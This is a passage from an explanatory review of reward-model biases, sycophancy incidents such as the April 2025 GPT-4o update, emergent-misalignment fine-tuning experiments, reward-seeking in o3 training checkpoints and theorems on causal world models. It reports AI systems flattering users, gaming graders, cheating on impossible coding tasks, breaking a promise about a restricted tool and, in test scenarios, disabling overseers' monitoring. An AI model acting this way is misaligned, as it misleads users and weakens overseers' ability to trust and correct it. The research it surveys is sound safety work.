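Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 2.30 points corresponds to a 91 per cent chance of being preferred. An auditor who tested only the varied prompts would have concluded that lists do not affect this reward model's scores. It is hard to call the preference on how-to requests a fault, because numbered steps make instructions easier to follow.

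Wang and colleagues also searched for biases that nobody had thought to test. A language model proposed properties that seemed to go with high rewards, the researchers measured the effect of each by rewriting answers, and the model then proposed variations on the most promising ones. A property counted as a bias if it raised the reward but made the answer worse, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 17 candidates left in the last round, 10 met both conditions on unseen prompts.

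The strangest preference was for three spaces between words in answers to political questions. The search found it because a typo in one of the sampled answers led to a series of proposals about typography. More worryingly, when a question was about a plausible but fictitious event, adding specific invented details to the answer raised its score by 2.52 points on average, although the judge favoured the embellished version only 15.6 per cent of the time.

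Reward models tend to give lower scores to answers that express doubt. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6 per cent on average. Between two wrong answers, all five models tended to favour the one stated without hesitation. Training an assistant on such scores rewards it for sounding confident whether or not it is right.

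To test for agreement with the user, they edited the question and left the answers alone, which avoids the problem of imperfect rewrites. They kept only questions on which a reward model gave the correct answer the highest score, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models switched to the user's answer in 24 to 63 per cent of cases, and Skywork-Llama did so in 31 per cent. The researchers tried to remove this tendency by deleting a single direction from the models' internal activity, but they couldn't reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with correct ones or making the models worse in some other way.

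Other measurements of sycophancy compare separately written answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes sampling 64 answers that agree with the user and 64 that correct the user, then counting the prompts on which the agreeing answers have the higher average score. This indicates what a policy would gain by agreeing. But the two groups may also differ in tone, length and many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of agreement.

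These audits all score a fixed collection of texts, so they can miss faults that appear once training changes what the assistant writes. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that a length penalty shortened an assistant's answers as intended but also made the assistant overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. No audit of length would have revealed these faults.

### Training a model to explain the scores

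Most audits begin with a list of suspect properties. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to write short explanations of why a given reward model scored one answer above another, such as "Directly answers the question before providing additional context."

Training had two stages. First, the explainer learned to imitate 4,825 sets of explanations by GPT-4o. Such explanations could be plausible and still be wrong about the reward model, so the second stage tested the explainer's own. For each of 4,000 pairs of answers, the explainer produced varied candidate explanations. For each candidate, another language model added the described behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise that answer's score, and removed it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower that answer's score. Explanations that passed both tests became the preferred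 examples for direct preference optimisation, and an equal number that didn't became the rejected ones.

He and colleagues evaluated the result on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models. The table gives the percentage of explanations that passed both tests, for the version of the explainer built on Qwen3-4B. The second column gives results for an earlier method that chooses from a fixed list of broad attributes, such as clarity.

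| Reward model | Fixed attributes | GPT-4o | Explainer after imitation only | Explainer after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21.1 | 35.6 | 32.3 | 48.4 |
| Skywork (1.7 billion parameters) | 23.1 | 35.0 | 27.1 | 41.4 |
| RM-Mistral | 19.2 | 38.1 | 38.0 | 42.9 |

Feedback from the edits clearly helped, and repeating the RM-Mistral experiment with three random seeds gave similar results. Still, most explanations failed at least one test, even though any change in the right direction, however small, counted as a pass.

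For a second measure, the researchers gave a judge one explanation at a time and asked which of the two answers fitted it better. For FsfairX, the judge picked the higher-scoring answer 91.6 per cent of the time. So the explainer nearly always named a feature that the winning answer had more of, but changing that feature moved the score as predicted in both directions only about half the time. Editing errors may explain some of those failures, but the gap is roughly what one would expect if many explanations describe the winning answer accurately without identifying why it scored higher.

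The edits here are single rewrites, without Reber and colleagues' correction. Testing in both directions offers some protection, because an editor that improved every text would raise the score in both tests and so fail the second. It doesn't protect against side effects that depend on the direction. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the question is "Why can cattle fly?" and the weaker answer is muddled about whether cattle have wings. To make it more direct, the editor inserted a statement that cattle cannot fly, and the score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. But the insertion also supplied a clear, correct answer that the original lacked. Two language models gave the edits an average score above 9 out of 10 for changing little else, though one of them had written the edits.

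To look for biases, the researchers kept explanations that passed both tests in cases where the reward model disagreed with people. From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral, they identified six suspect behaviours: padding, polished or technical wording, repeating the user's own details, widening the scope, assertive phrasing and adding precise figures for uncertainty. The last seems at odds with Fein and colleagues' result on hedging. A confidence range may sound expert where a plain admission of doubt sounds weak, but this is only a guess, because the two audits used different reward models. Later, He and colleagues fine-tuned the reward models against these behaviours, with some success.

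### Whether the model or its raters have the bias

People may actually like lists, confidence and flattery. If so, the reward model accurately reflects their taste, and any fault lies in their feedback. Collecting more comparisons from the same people would then reproduce the bias instead of correcting it.

Bharadwaj and colleagues showed people the same edited pairs that they gave to the models, with 100 pairs for each of five features and three people per pair. The results differed by feature. On lists, four reward models favoured the edited version about as often as people did and disagreed with the human majority on 12.6 per cent of pairs. They chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did. On vague answers and needless jargon, however, they disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Language models acting as judges chose the flattering answer in about 75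 to 85 per cent of pairs, compared with about 50 per cent for people.

A perfectly accurate reward model can still disagree with people often. Suppose each person independently prefers the longer answer with a probability of 0.55. A correct Bradley–Terry model scores the longer answer 0.2 points higher in every pair, but the majority of three people will prefer it in only 57.5 per cent of pairs, so the model disagrees with the majority in 42.5 per cent. The reported average disagreement across all features and models was 39.4 per cent, which alone is weak evidence that the models are wrong. The direction of the preferences is better evidence. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between a feature and people's choices was −0.12, while the correlation with a strong reward model's choices was +0.36. Random variation among raters would weaken a correlation but wouldn't reverse it.

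Jargon is probably the clearest case of a learned spurious feature. In a sample of the reward models' training data, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time when only one of the two answers contained it. But in the edited pairs, where jargon was the main difference, people liked it less than the training data would suggest. A natural explanation is that jargon accompanied something people did value, such as expertise, and the reward models learned to score the jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people may instead notice a feature more when it is isolated. Under either explanation, the models' preference for jargon differs from the one people express when jargon is the main difference between two answers.

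Comparing reward models gives separate evidence that raters' tastes are not the only source of spurious preferences. Three of the models in Fein and colleagues' audit came from the same training pipeline but started from different language models. They agreed with mistaken users 24, 31 and 43 per cent of the time. Raters' tastes can't explain these differences, because they were the same for all three models. *Reward models inherit value biases from pretraining* reports a similar pattern across ten open reward models. Those built on Llama had a robust preference for words associated with "agency", one of two broad dimensions that psychologists use to describe values.

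Written instructions may not be enough to prevent a bias when the rater is a language model. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes fitting a reward model to the choices of a Gemma model that had been told to follow the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the fitted reward gave sycophancy a positive weight.

A preference shared by raters and a reward model can still be mistaken. If a user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question, the answer is wrong no matter how many people like having it confirmed. There is no such outside standard for lists and bold text, so an auditor who calls a preference for them spurious is partly stating a preference about style.

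### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of this kind in a deployed assistant began with feedback from users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fullest description of what followed, reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

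OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes users' ratings probably added to the shift, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

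OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. Offline evaluations included maths, coding, chat performance and personality, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided not to hold back the update on those impressions alone. It later called this "the wrong call".

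By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This removed the whole update, including the parts that may have been harmless. The company has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good.

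OpenAI's account doesn't establish that thumbs-up ratings made the model sycophantic. Several things changed at once, and OpenAI describes no training run that left out one of them while keeping the rest. Withdrawing the whole update can show that it was responsible, but not which change was. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says that each change "may have played a part". In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI also published no measurements of how sycophantic the model was before and after the update, so outsiders can't check the size of the effect.

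OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the release of GPT-5.1. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of mentions of "goblin". That works out at about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward designed to encourage this personality tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same task without either word.

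This evidence comes much closer to identifying a cause than anything published about GPT-4o, because it identifies a particular reward and shows what that reward favoured. But the outputs were different answers to the same task, so the answers with goblins may also have been more playful throughout, which the reward was meant to encourage. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the same answer again would have shown whether the reward favoured the word itself.

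Only the Nerdy setting rewarded mentions of goblins and gremlins, but during training they rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. OpenAI thinks that some of the model's own outputs, including ones that mentioned goblins, then became training examples for later models. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training when the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy personality.

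## Fine-tuning experiments on how language models extend the values they are taught

OpenAI rewarded mentions of goblins under only one of ChatGPT's personalities, but the habit spread to answers given without that personality. Researchers study this kind of spread by fine-tuning a model, which means training it a little further on a small set of examples. They teach it one narrow behaviour and then measure what else changed. Language models have an advantage over maze agents because in pretraining they learn to predict an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of judgements about honesty, cruelty and fairness. One might expect a model that already has these concepts to extend a lesson roughly as a person would.

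### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour far beyond that task. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), they fine-tuned models to write insecure code for users who hadn't asked for it. The models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed harmful preferences on subjects unrelated to programming. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not, and neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code presented as educational. Betley and colleagues called the effect "emergent misalignment".

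The usual test for misalignment consists of eight open-ended questions. A language model grades each answer, which counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 per cent for alignment and above 50 per cent for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the results change substantially when researchers regrade the same answers with a different judge or threshold. The grades also don't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability, so the paper presents a benchmark that compares each harmful dataset with a matched benign one and reports capability alongside eight kinds of bad behaviour.

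Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, measured misalignment with four tests: the eight questions, a test of truthfulness, and two scenarios in which a model could disable its overseers' monitoring or frame a colleague. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on unpopular aesthetic preferences raised its average misalignment from 0.03 to 0.49. Further fine-tuning on 2,000 harmless examples lowered it to between 0.05 and 0.08. The type of harmless example made little difference for GPT-4.1, and general knowledge questions worked about as well as correct medical advice.

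The same harmless data worked less reliably when training began with them. In one open model, Qwen2.5-32B, training first on correct medical or financial advice worsened the damage from later training on risky financial advice. The order of training also had a small effect on Brown and Young's maze agents.

Fixes that appear to work can also be incomplete. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which further benign fine-tuning hid the misalignment from general tests but left it intact on prompts resembling the original training data. Tagade and colleagues saw something similar when they asked their models "Who are you?" 100 times. Most of the misaligned models gave varied and often false answers, but GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code seemed normal until the researchers told it to respond in a Python string.

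Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*. A model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is then evidence about what the Assistant is like. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's code is probably careless or malicious, so the model learns to simulate an Assistant that is careless or malicious in other situations too. Someone who writes insecure code because the user asked for it is only following instructions, which would explain why the educational version did not have this effect. Tagade and colleagues also think the Assistant's character changes, but they interpret the scattered answers about identity as a sign that the old character broke down, not that the model adopted a coherent bad one.

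Another explanation, which *Knowingly Wrong* attributes to Soligo and colleagues, is that training finds a broadly misaligned solution more easily than a narrow one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues varied the learning schedule to look for runs that fitted the narrow data equally well with less broad harm. They found no strong examples, which fits Soligo and colleagues' account, although they tried only one narrow dataset. The account also resembles the results of Elliott and colleagues' grid experiments, in which networks learned to head for the corner before they learned to find the cheese.

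### Why this is not ordinary goal misgeneralisation

Emergent misalignment falls outside Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation because the training examples are themselves bad. A model fine-tuned on insecure code would be behaving badly even if it only wrote insecure code, but its bad behaviour also spreads, surprisingly, to requests unrelated to code.

Both involve ambiguity, since "write insecure code" and "be harmful in general" lead to the same answers to the training prompts.

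The boundary is also less sharp than the insecure-code experiment suggests. Training GPT-4.1 on unpopular taste in art, which harms nobody, badly misaligned it. Well-intended training can also have bad side effects. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warmer and found that they became more sycophantic and made substantially more errors. This is closer to the textbook case, unless the warm examples themselves contained flattery.

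### Training on one value at a time

Liu and colleagues measured such side effects systematically. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, each concrete enough to judge from a single exchange. They then fine-tuned four open base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on one value at a time. One method was direct preference optimisation on 4,000 pairs of answers in which one answer followed the value much better than the other. The other method was imitation of synthetic answers that followed the value, starting from 5,000 prompts per value. Existing preference data covered only 49 of the values well enough, so in the main comparison they trained on those 49 and tested on all 66.

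The test consisted of 11,188 scenarios, each of which forced a choice between two values. Let a be a base model's average score for following some value across the scenarios that involve it, and a′ its score after fine-tuning on a different value. The effect is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises, and G = (a′ − a) / a if it falls.

If training on one value raises another's score from 0.6 to 0.8, it closes half of the gap to 1, so G is 0.5. If the score falls from 0.6 to 0.3, it loses half its value, so G is −0.5. Because every scenario sets two values against each other, a gain for one is roughly a loss for the other. G therefore measures how a model's priorities shift, but not whether the model is better or worse overall.

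Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these effects before training. Comparing the values' written descriptions, on the assumption that values with similar meanings rise and fall together, was nearly useless for this. A standard measure of text similarity had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the measured effects.

Methods that used the model's internal activity did much better, and the best reached a correlation of 0.45. One of them records the activity on answers that follow a value, subtracts the activity on answers that oppose it, and averages over many prompts. This gives each value a direction in the model's internal activity, and two values count as similar if their directions are close. No method of this kind could exceed a correlation of about 0.89, because it gives each pair of values a single similarity score, while training on honesty might affect kindness more than training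 on kindness affects honesty.

A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ranks, so a developer could use it to choose which side effects to check but not to rule any out. The failure of the descriptions is more informative, because it suggests that a value's written description is a poor guide to what else a model learns when it is taught that value. A crude measure of similarity can't fully explain this failure, since the same text-comparison model did substantially better when it compared example answers.

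Liu and colleagues trained copies of one model on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted a reply that violated those values into each model's conversations. Models whose six values had similar internal directions were afterwards more likely to return to the values they were taught (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the values' written descriptions did not significantly predict this. These results could matter for developers who teach many values at once.

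### Predicting how far a trait spreads

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) asked the narrower question of how much unsafe advice a model will give on other subjects if fine-tuning makes it give unsafe medical advice. They fine-tuned five models from four families, varying the amount of data, the learning rate and other settings. Some runs taught unsafe advice on medicine or extreme sports, and others taught sycophancy on legal or medical questions. A language model then judged what share of the answers in each subject showed the trait.

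The shares fell close to a straight line after a transformation. Let Φ⁻¹ convert a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes 1. Then

Φ⁻¹(share in the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(share in the training subject).

Each pair of subjects has its own α and β, which are mostly the same across models. The line accounted for 97 per cent of the variation for unsafe advice on medicine and do-it-yourself projects, and at least 90 per cent for each of the 14 pairs in the main analysis.

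In the harder test of predicting a model left out of the fit, the median share of variation explained was still 94 per cent for sycophancy but fell to 67 per cent for unsafe advice. The slope from sports to medicine was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B and ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

Standard ways of restraining fine-tuning mostly reduced the trait in other subjects by teaching less of it in the training subject, which moved the model along the same line. Training only the last three layers of the network did lower the slope for unsafe advice. Between medicine and do-it-yourself projects, training the last three layers gave a slope of 0.37, and training the first three gave 0.63. For illustration, suppose the trait rises from 50 to 84 per cent in medicine and starts at 16 per cent in do-it-yourself projects. It would then reach about 26 per cent there with the lower slope and 36 per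 cent with the higher one. Sycophancy spread almost completely whichever layers the researchers trained, and they don't know why the choice of layers matters for unsafe advice.

### Whether pretraining narrows the choice of goals

These experiments bear on a dispute about whether agents that learn the wrong goals in simulated worlds are a good guide to language models. A maze agent starts with no concept of cheese, so it may well learn to seek a corner instead. But a language model already represents what people mean by helpfulness, and perhaps a modest amount of training is enough to make that its goal.

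Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* defends this view. To predict how people argue about a broken promise, a model has to represent what a promise commits someone to. Later training then makes some of the behaviour shaped by pretraining more likely, instead of building values from nothing. The essay grants that a model can portray good character without having it, and that pretraining also teaches human vices, such as cutting corners under pressure. It adds that pretraining would deserve little credit if developers could align a system that had never learned from human-made data as readily as they align a language model.

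Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, adds that judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. Reward models are often small additions to a large language model, which suggests to him that the language model has already learned most of what they need. He acknowledges that a policy optimised directly against a reward model could still find its errors. This is a large exception, since a leading reward model built on a pretrained language model gave higher scores to answers with invented details.

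Supporters differ in their confidence. John Wentworth gave the idea about a 10 per cent chance in his early essay *Alignment By Default*. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who co-wrote *Catastrophic Goodhart*, argues in *Alignment will happen by default; what's next?* that current methods will probably suffice. One reader replied that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible coding tasks 35 per cent of the time, even when the prompt asked it to report such tasks.

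The most direct support comes from a small experiment at Anthropic. Researchers trained two models on different documents about the models' values. One set of documents explained certain cheese preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other explained them by pro-American values. Both models then received the same fine-tuning on cheese preferences, and each generalised from those preferences to the value described in its own documents. The fine-tuning data fitted both values, as with the coin and the wall, and the earlier documents determined which one each model learned. But the researchers wrote those documents for the experiment, so it doesn't show that training on ordinary text would lead models to the goals developers want.

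Evidence from broader training is mixed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that the way pretraining data discuss AI affects how aligned a model becomes, and that later training weakens this effect but does not remove it. Zhang and colleagues could predict a model's alignment scores after narrow fine-tuning from its internal activity beforehand, which also suggests that the starting point matters. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about aligned AI improved its scores on tests close to those documents. But on more realistic chat and agent tests, training on documents about misaligned AI gave similar scores to training on documents about aligned AI.

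Emergent misalignment supports part of the optimistic view, since it suggests that a little data can select a broad pattern of behaviour the model could already represent, although the pattern selected is a bad one. *The Assistant Axis* similarly reports that post-training ties models only loosely to their usual helpful persona.

The opposing view is that having the right concept doesn't help if training rewards something else. *What Values May an AI Learn?* considers a simplified chatbot with a critic that learns to predict people's ratings. It argues that training is likely to produce something like Friedl and colleagues' evaluation simulator, because telling users what they already believe is about as simple a rule as honesty and predicts their ratings better. The essay concedes that its critic starts from scratch, and that learning from human text probably helps make current models mostly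 nice. It says this influence will probably fade as developers use more reinforcement learning.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested something close to that prediction on checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one style of code while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If a model follows the grader, its two copies should write different code, and the size of the difference shows how strongly it follows the grader.

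The difference tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, while differences between authorities other than the grader stayed close to zero. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test of this, a model had promised not to use a restricted tool and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. To check the method, the researchers applied it to a model that others had trained to exploit rewards, and the difference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

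This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model with ordinary pretraining more responsive to its grader. It comes from a single run without safety training, so it doesn't show how much the released o3 behaved this way. It also shows a weakness in the argument from pretraining, because a model learns concepts of both graders and honesty from human text, and later training can favor behavior based on either.

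The dispute is hardest to settle for situations in which an AI could seize power. *What Values May an AI Learn?* points out that nobody can test such situations safely, because a failure might leave people unable to correct it. Mukherjee and colleagues' lines don't solve this problem, because fitting one requires measuring how at least some models behave in the new situation. Liu and colleagues' method can make predictions without such measurements, but they could check its accuracy only on scenarios they could run.

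## Theorems on what causal knowledge guarantees for agents and for preference data

Developers cannot test an AI system in every situation it might meet, so they want some property that guarantees good behaviour without such tests. Causal knowledge might provide such a guarantee, because when circumstances change, correlations often break while most of the mechanisms behind them keep working. A system that knows the mechanisms can work out what will happen. Since 2024, researchers have proved several theorems that make this idea precise. Most of them concern what an agent must know about its environment, and a separate result concerns what can be learned about people's preferences from the comparisons they make.

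### What a robust agent must know

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, asked whether an agent could adapt to many changes in its environment without learning how that environment works. The answer wasn't obvious, because neural networks have other inductive biases that might help them generalise.

Their agent observes some features of its environment, makes one decision and receives a utility. A distribution shift in this setting is a "local intervention", which changes a variable by a fixed rule that does not depend on any other variable. Examples are setting a temperature to 20°C and adding 5 degrees to it. Random mixtures of such interventions also count. The agent knows which shift has occurred but cannot practise in the new conditions. The results also apply to an agent that copes with unknown shifts, because it could cope with known ones by ignoring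 the extra information.

Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent has zero regret under every such shift, its decisions determine the complete causal model of everything that influences the utility, including which variables affect which and how strongly. If its regret is at most δ, its decisions determine an approximate model, whose errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. Conversely, they prove that anyone with an approximately correct causal model can find policies with low regret under these shifts, for any given utility function. The first two results hold for "almost all" environments. The exceptions need an exact coincidence, such as a variable that changes how widely outcomes vary but never their average.

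Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who assesses patients' risk from their symptoms and medical history. She moves to a new ward where patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. She knows about the treatment, but she can't make random decisions to see what happens. A symptom that pointed to a serious disease on her old ward may now be a side effect. To keep making good decisions under a wide range of such changes, she has to know how treatments affect diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI would need the same knowledge to match her.

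### Recovering the model from the agent's decisions

The proof includes a procedure for an observer who knows the utility function and sees only the agent's decisions. The observer mixes two conditions in different proportions and looks for the proportion at which the agent's decision switches.

A much simplified hospital ward shows how this works. The numbers come from an example in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025), which uses abstract variables. The doctor says whether a patient is sick or well, and scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Without treatment, 70 per cent of patients are sick, and with treatment, 10 per cent are. The doctor knows these figures, but the observer doesn't.

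1. The observer asks about a patient from an untreated ward. The doctor says "sick".
2. The observer now draws the patient from the untreated ward with probability q, and otherwise from a group in which everyone is well. The doctor knows q.
3. As q falls, the doctor's answer changes to "well" at q = 5/7.
4. At that point both answers must be equally good, so exactly half of the patients are sick. All the sick ones come from the untreated ward, so the share of sick patients there is 0.5 ÷ 5/7 = 0.7.

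The doctor says "well" for a treated ward, so the observer mixes in a group in which everyone is sick. Her answer switches when the treated patients make up q = 5/9 of the mix. Half of the mix is well at that point, so 0.5 ÷ 5/9 = 0.9 of the treated patients are well. Setting the treatment from outside therefore lowers the share of sick patients from 70 to 10 per cent, and the observer can draw an arrow from treatment to illness. In an environment with more variables, the observer holds the others fixed to separate direct causes from indirect ones. The procedure starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works back to their causes.

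If the doctor is imperfect, the observer's estimate is less precise. If she tolerates a regret of 0.05, she might switch anywhere between q = 0.68 and q = 0.75, so the observer's estimate for the untreated ward could be anything from 67 to 74 per cent. The observer might then miss a treatment that lowered the share of sick patients from 70 to 69 per cent, which is why the approximate model can leave out weak influences. Richens and Everitt also tested how the procedure's accuracy depends on regret, using simulated agents in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables.

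The agent "must have learned" the causal model in the sense that its policy contains enough information to calculate the model. The proof does not show that the agent stores anything like a causal graph, or consults one when it decides.

### Conditions on the result

The theorems require the agent to cope with interventions on every variable that influences the utility, including variables it never observes. Real systems are robust to far fewer changes. Richens and Everitt expect that such systems still have some causal knowledge, but the theorems don't establish how much. They also don't cover shifts that are hard to describe as interventions, such as a new variable appearing or a change in which cases reach the agent.

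Even when an agent needs causal knowledge, training may not be able to supply it. For example, a system might learn to predict a disease from a symptom using data on how often the two occur together. The same frequencies could arise whether the disease causes the symptom or the symptom causes the disease, but the right prediction after a shift depends on which is true. Without further assumptions or data from other conditions, no learning algorithm can guarantee low regret under every shift in the two variables.

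Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect anything in the environment that influences the utility. This is reasonable for a doctor who only assesses risk, but not for one who prescribes drugs, or for most robots. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) drops this assumption. It proves that robust agents must have learned the causal model even when their actions change the environment, and applies the result to tasks with many successive decisions and incomplete observations.

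*Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025), a workshop paper on the same work, describes an AI that controls a garden sprinkler. The month influences rain, and both rain and the sprinkler can wet the grass. The AI gains utility when the grass is wet and loses some whenever it uses the sprinkler. In this version, the observer must already know how the variables directly affected by the decision behave. Here, that means knowing how likely the grass is to be wet for each combination of rain and watering. The observer can then recover how rain depends on the month. The agent must also be exactly optimal under every mixture of local interventions. In the paper with the numerical example, Ceriscioli and Mohan described an extension to nearly optimal agents as work in progress.

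### Agents that can pursue many goals

A general-purpose assistant has to handle new goals as well as new conditions. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that stays in one environment and receives different goals, each made up of steps. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be to either repair a machine through a series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent observes the whole environment, which has finitely many states, and it can't get stuck in any of them.

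Suppose that, for every goal of up to n steps, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues prove that its choices then determine the probability P of each transition (the chance that an action in one state leads to another state) with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.25 when n = 10 and at most 0.024 when n = 1,000. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if its success rate holds for very long goals.

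The recovery procedure again relies on finding where the agent's choice switches. Suppose an observer wants to know how often pulling a lever opens a door. The observer offers the agent two goals: the door opens at most k times in the next 100 pulls, or it opens more than k times. The agent's first action shows which goal it is attempting, and a capable agent attempts the likelier one. If its choice switches when k is about 30, the lever opens the door roughly 30 per cent of the time.

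None of this applies to an agent that optimises only the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any of the transition probabilities from such an agent's policy, even if the policy is optimal, because the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work and not the probability that it will.

They also tested agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, so the formula guaranteed nothing. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

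*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and agents that act partly at random. For random agents, δ must be below one half, as the lever example shows. An agent that chooses between the two alternatives by tossing a fair coin succeeds half the time, which is at least half as often as the best agent, but we can learn nothing about the lever from its choices.

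An agent needs less causal knowledge to handle new goals than to handle new environments. If two variables always change together within one time step, the agent can plan for any goal without knowing which one influences the other. The direction matters only if something intervenes on one of them. A system that follows a wide variety of instructions may therefore still lack the causal knowledge it needs when its environment changes.

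### A correct model with the wrong goal

All of these theorems concern knowledge of the world. Each assumes a given utility or goal and measures the agent's performance against it, so none can show that an agent has the goal its developers intended.

The theorem assumes that an agent has low regret under every shift. If the regret is relative to the intended utility, this assumption already rules out goal misgeneralisation, which would cause high regret in some new situation. If the regret is relative to a proxy, the theorem still applies, and implies that an agent which robustly pursues the wrong goal must understand its environment. The converse result, that a good causal model yields good policies, also holds for any utility function. An agent with perfect knowledge of CoinRun's enemies, jumps and obstacles could use it to reach either the coin or the wall.

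The method of Richens and colleagues infers the environment from the goal and the policy, so an observer who is wrong about the goal will also misjudge what the agent knows. Suppose the doctor considers a false alarm 1.5 times as bad as a missed illness. She then says "sick" only if more than 60 per cent of the patients are sick, and with the untreated ward she switches at q = 6/7. An observer who thinks she treats both errors as equally bad will conclude that 58 per cent of untreated patients are sick, when the true figure is 70 per cent.

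In this example, the observer could discover the mistake by mixing a group in which everyone is sick with a group in which everyone is well, so that the share of sick patients is known. The observer would then see the doctor switch at 60 per cent instead of 50. This works only because the two sets of values imply different decisions for some of the mixtures. Under goal-environment ambiguity, they imply the same decision in every training situation.

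The theorems give a reason for concern about agents that learn from ratings. The recovered model covers whatever influences the utility, so if the utility is a rater's approval, an agent that wins approval under every shift must have learned what influences raters, including their blind spots. Friedl and colleagues' evaluation simulator would rely on this knowledge.

Later work on causal models keeps values separate. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, define such a model as a collection of parts, including the utility function, and argue that each part needs its own guarantee. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, show how an agent such as a delivery rover could plan after an unknown change in friction or visibility. As it acts, the agent updates its beliefs about which mechanism has changed. But the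 agent's reward function is part of the problem description, and the method would not correct a reward that was wrong from the start.

### When comparisons identify rewards

Developers who want to learn the reward itself usually rely on people's comparisons. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, ask when such data support causal conclusions. They treat a comparison like a medical trial, in which the "treatment" is a prompt with two answers and the outcome is the person's choice. In principle, each person has a potential choice for every possible prompt and pair of answers. The data record only the choices for the pairs that person actually saw. Three assumptions allow developers to infer the rest:

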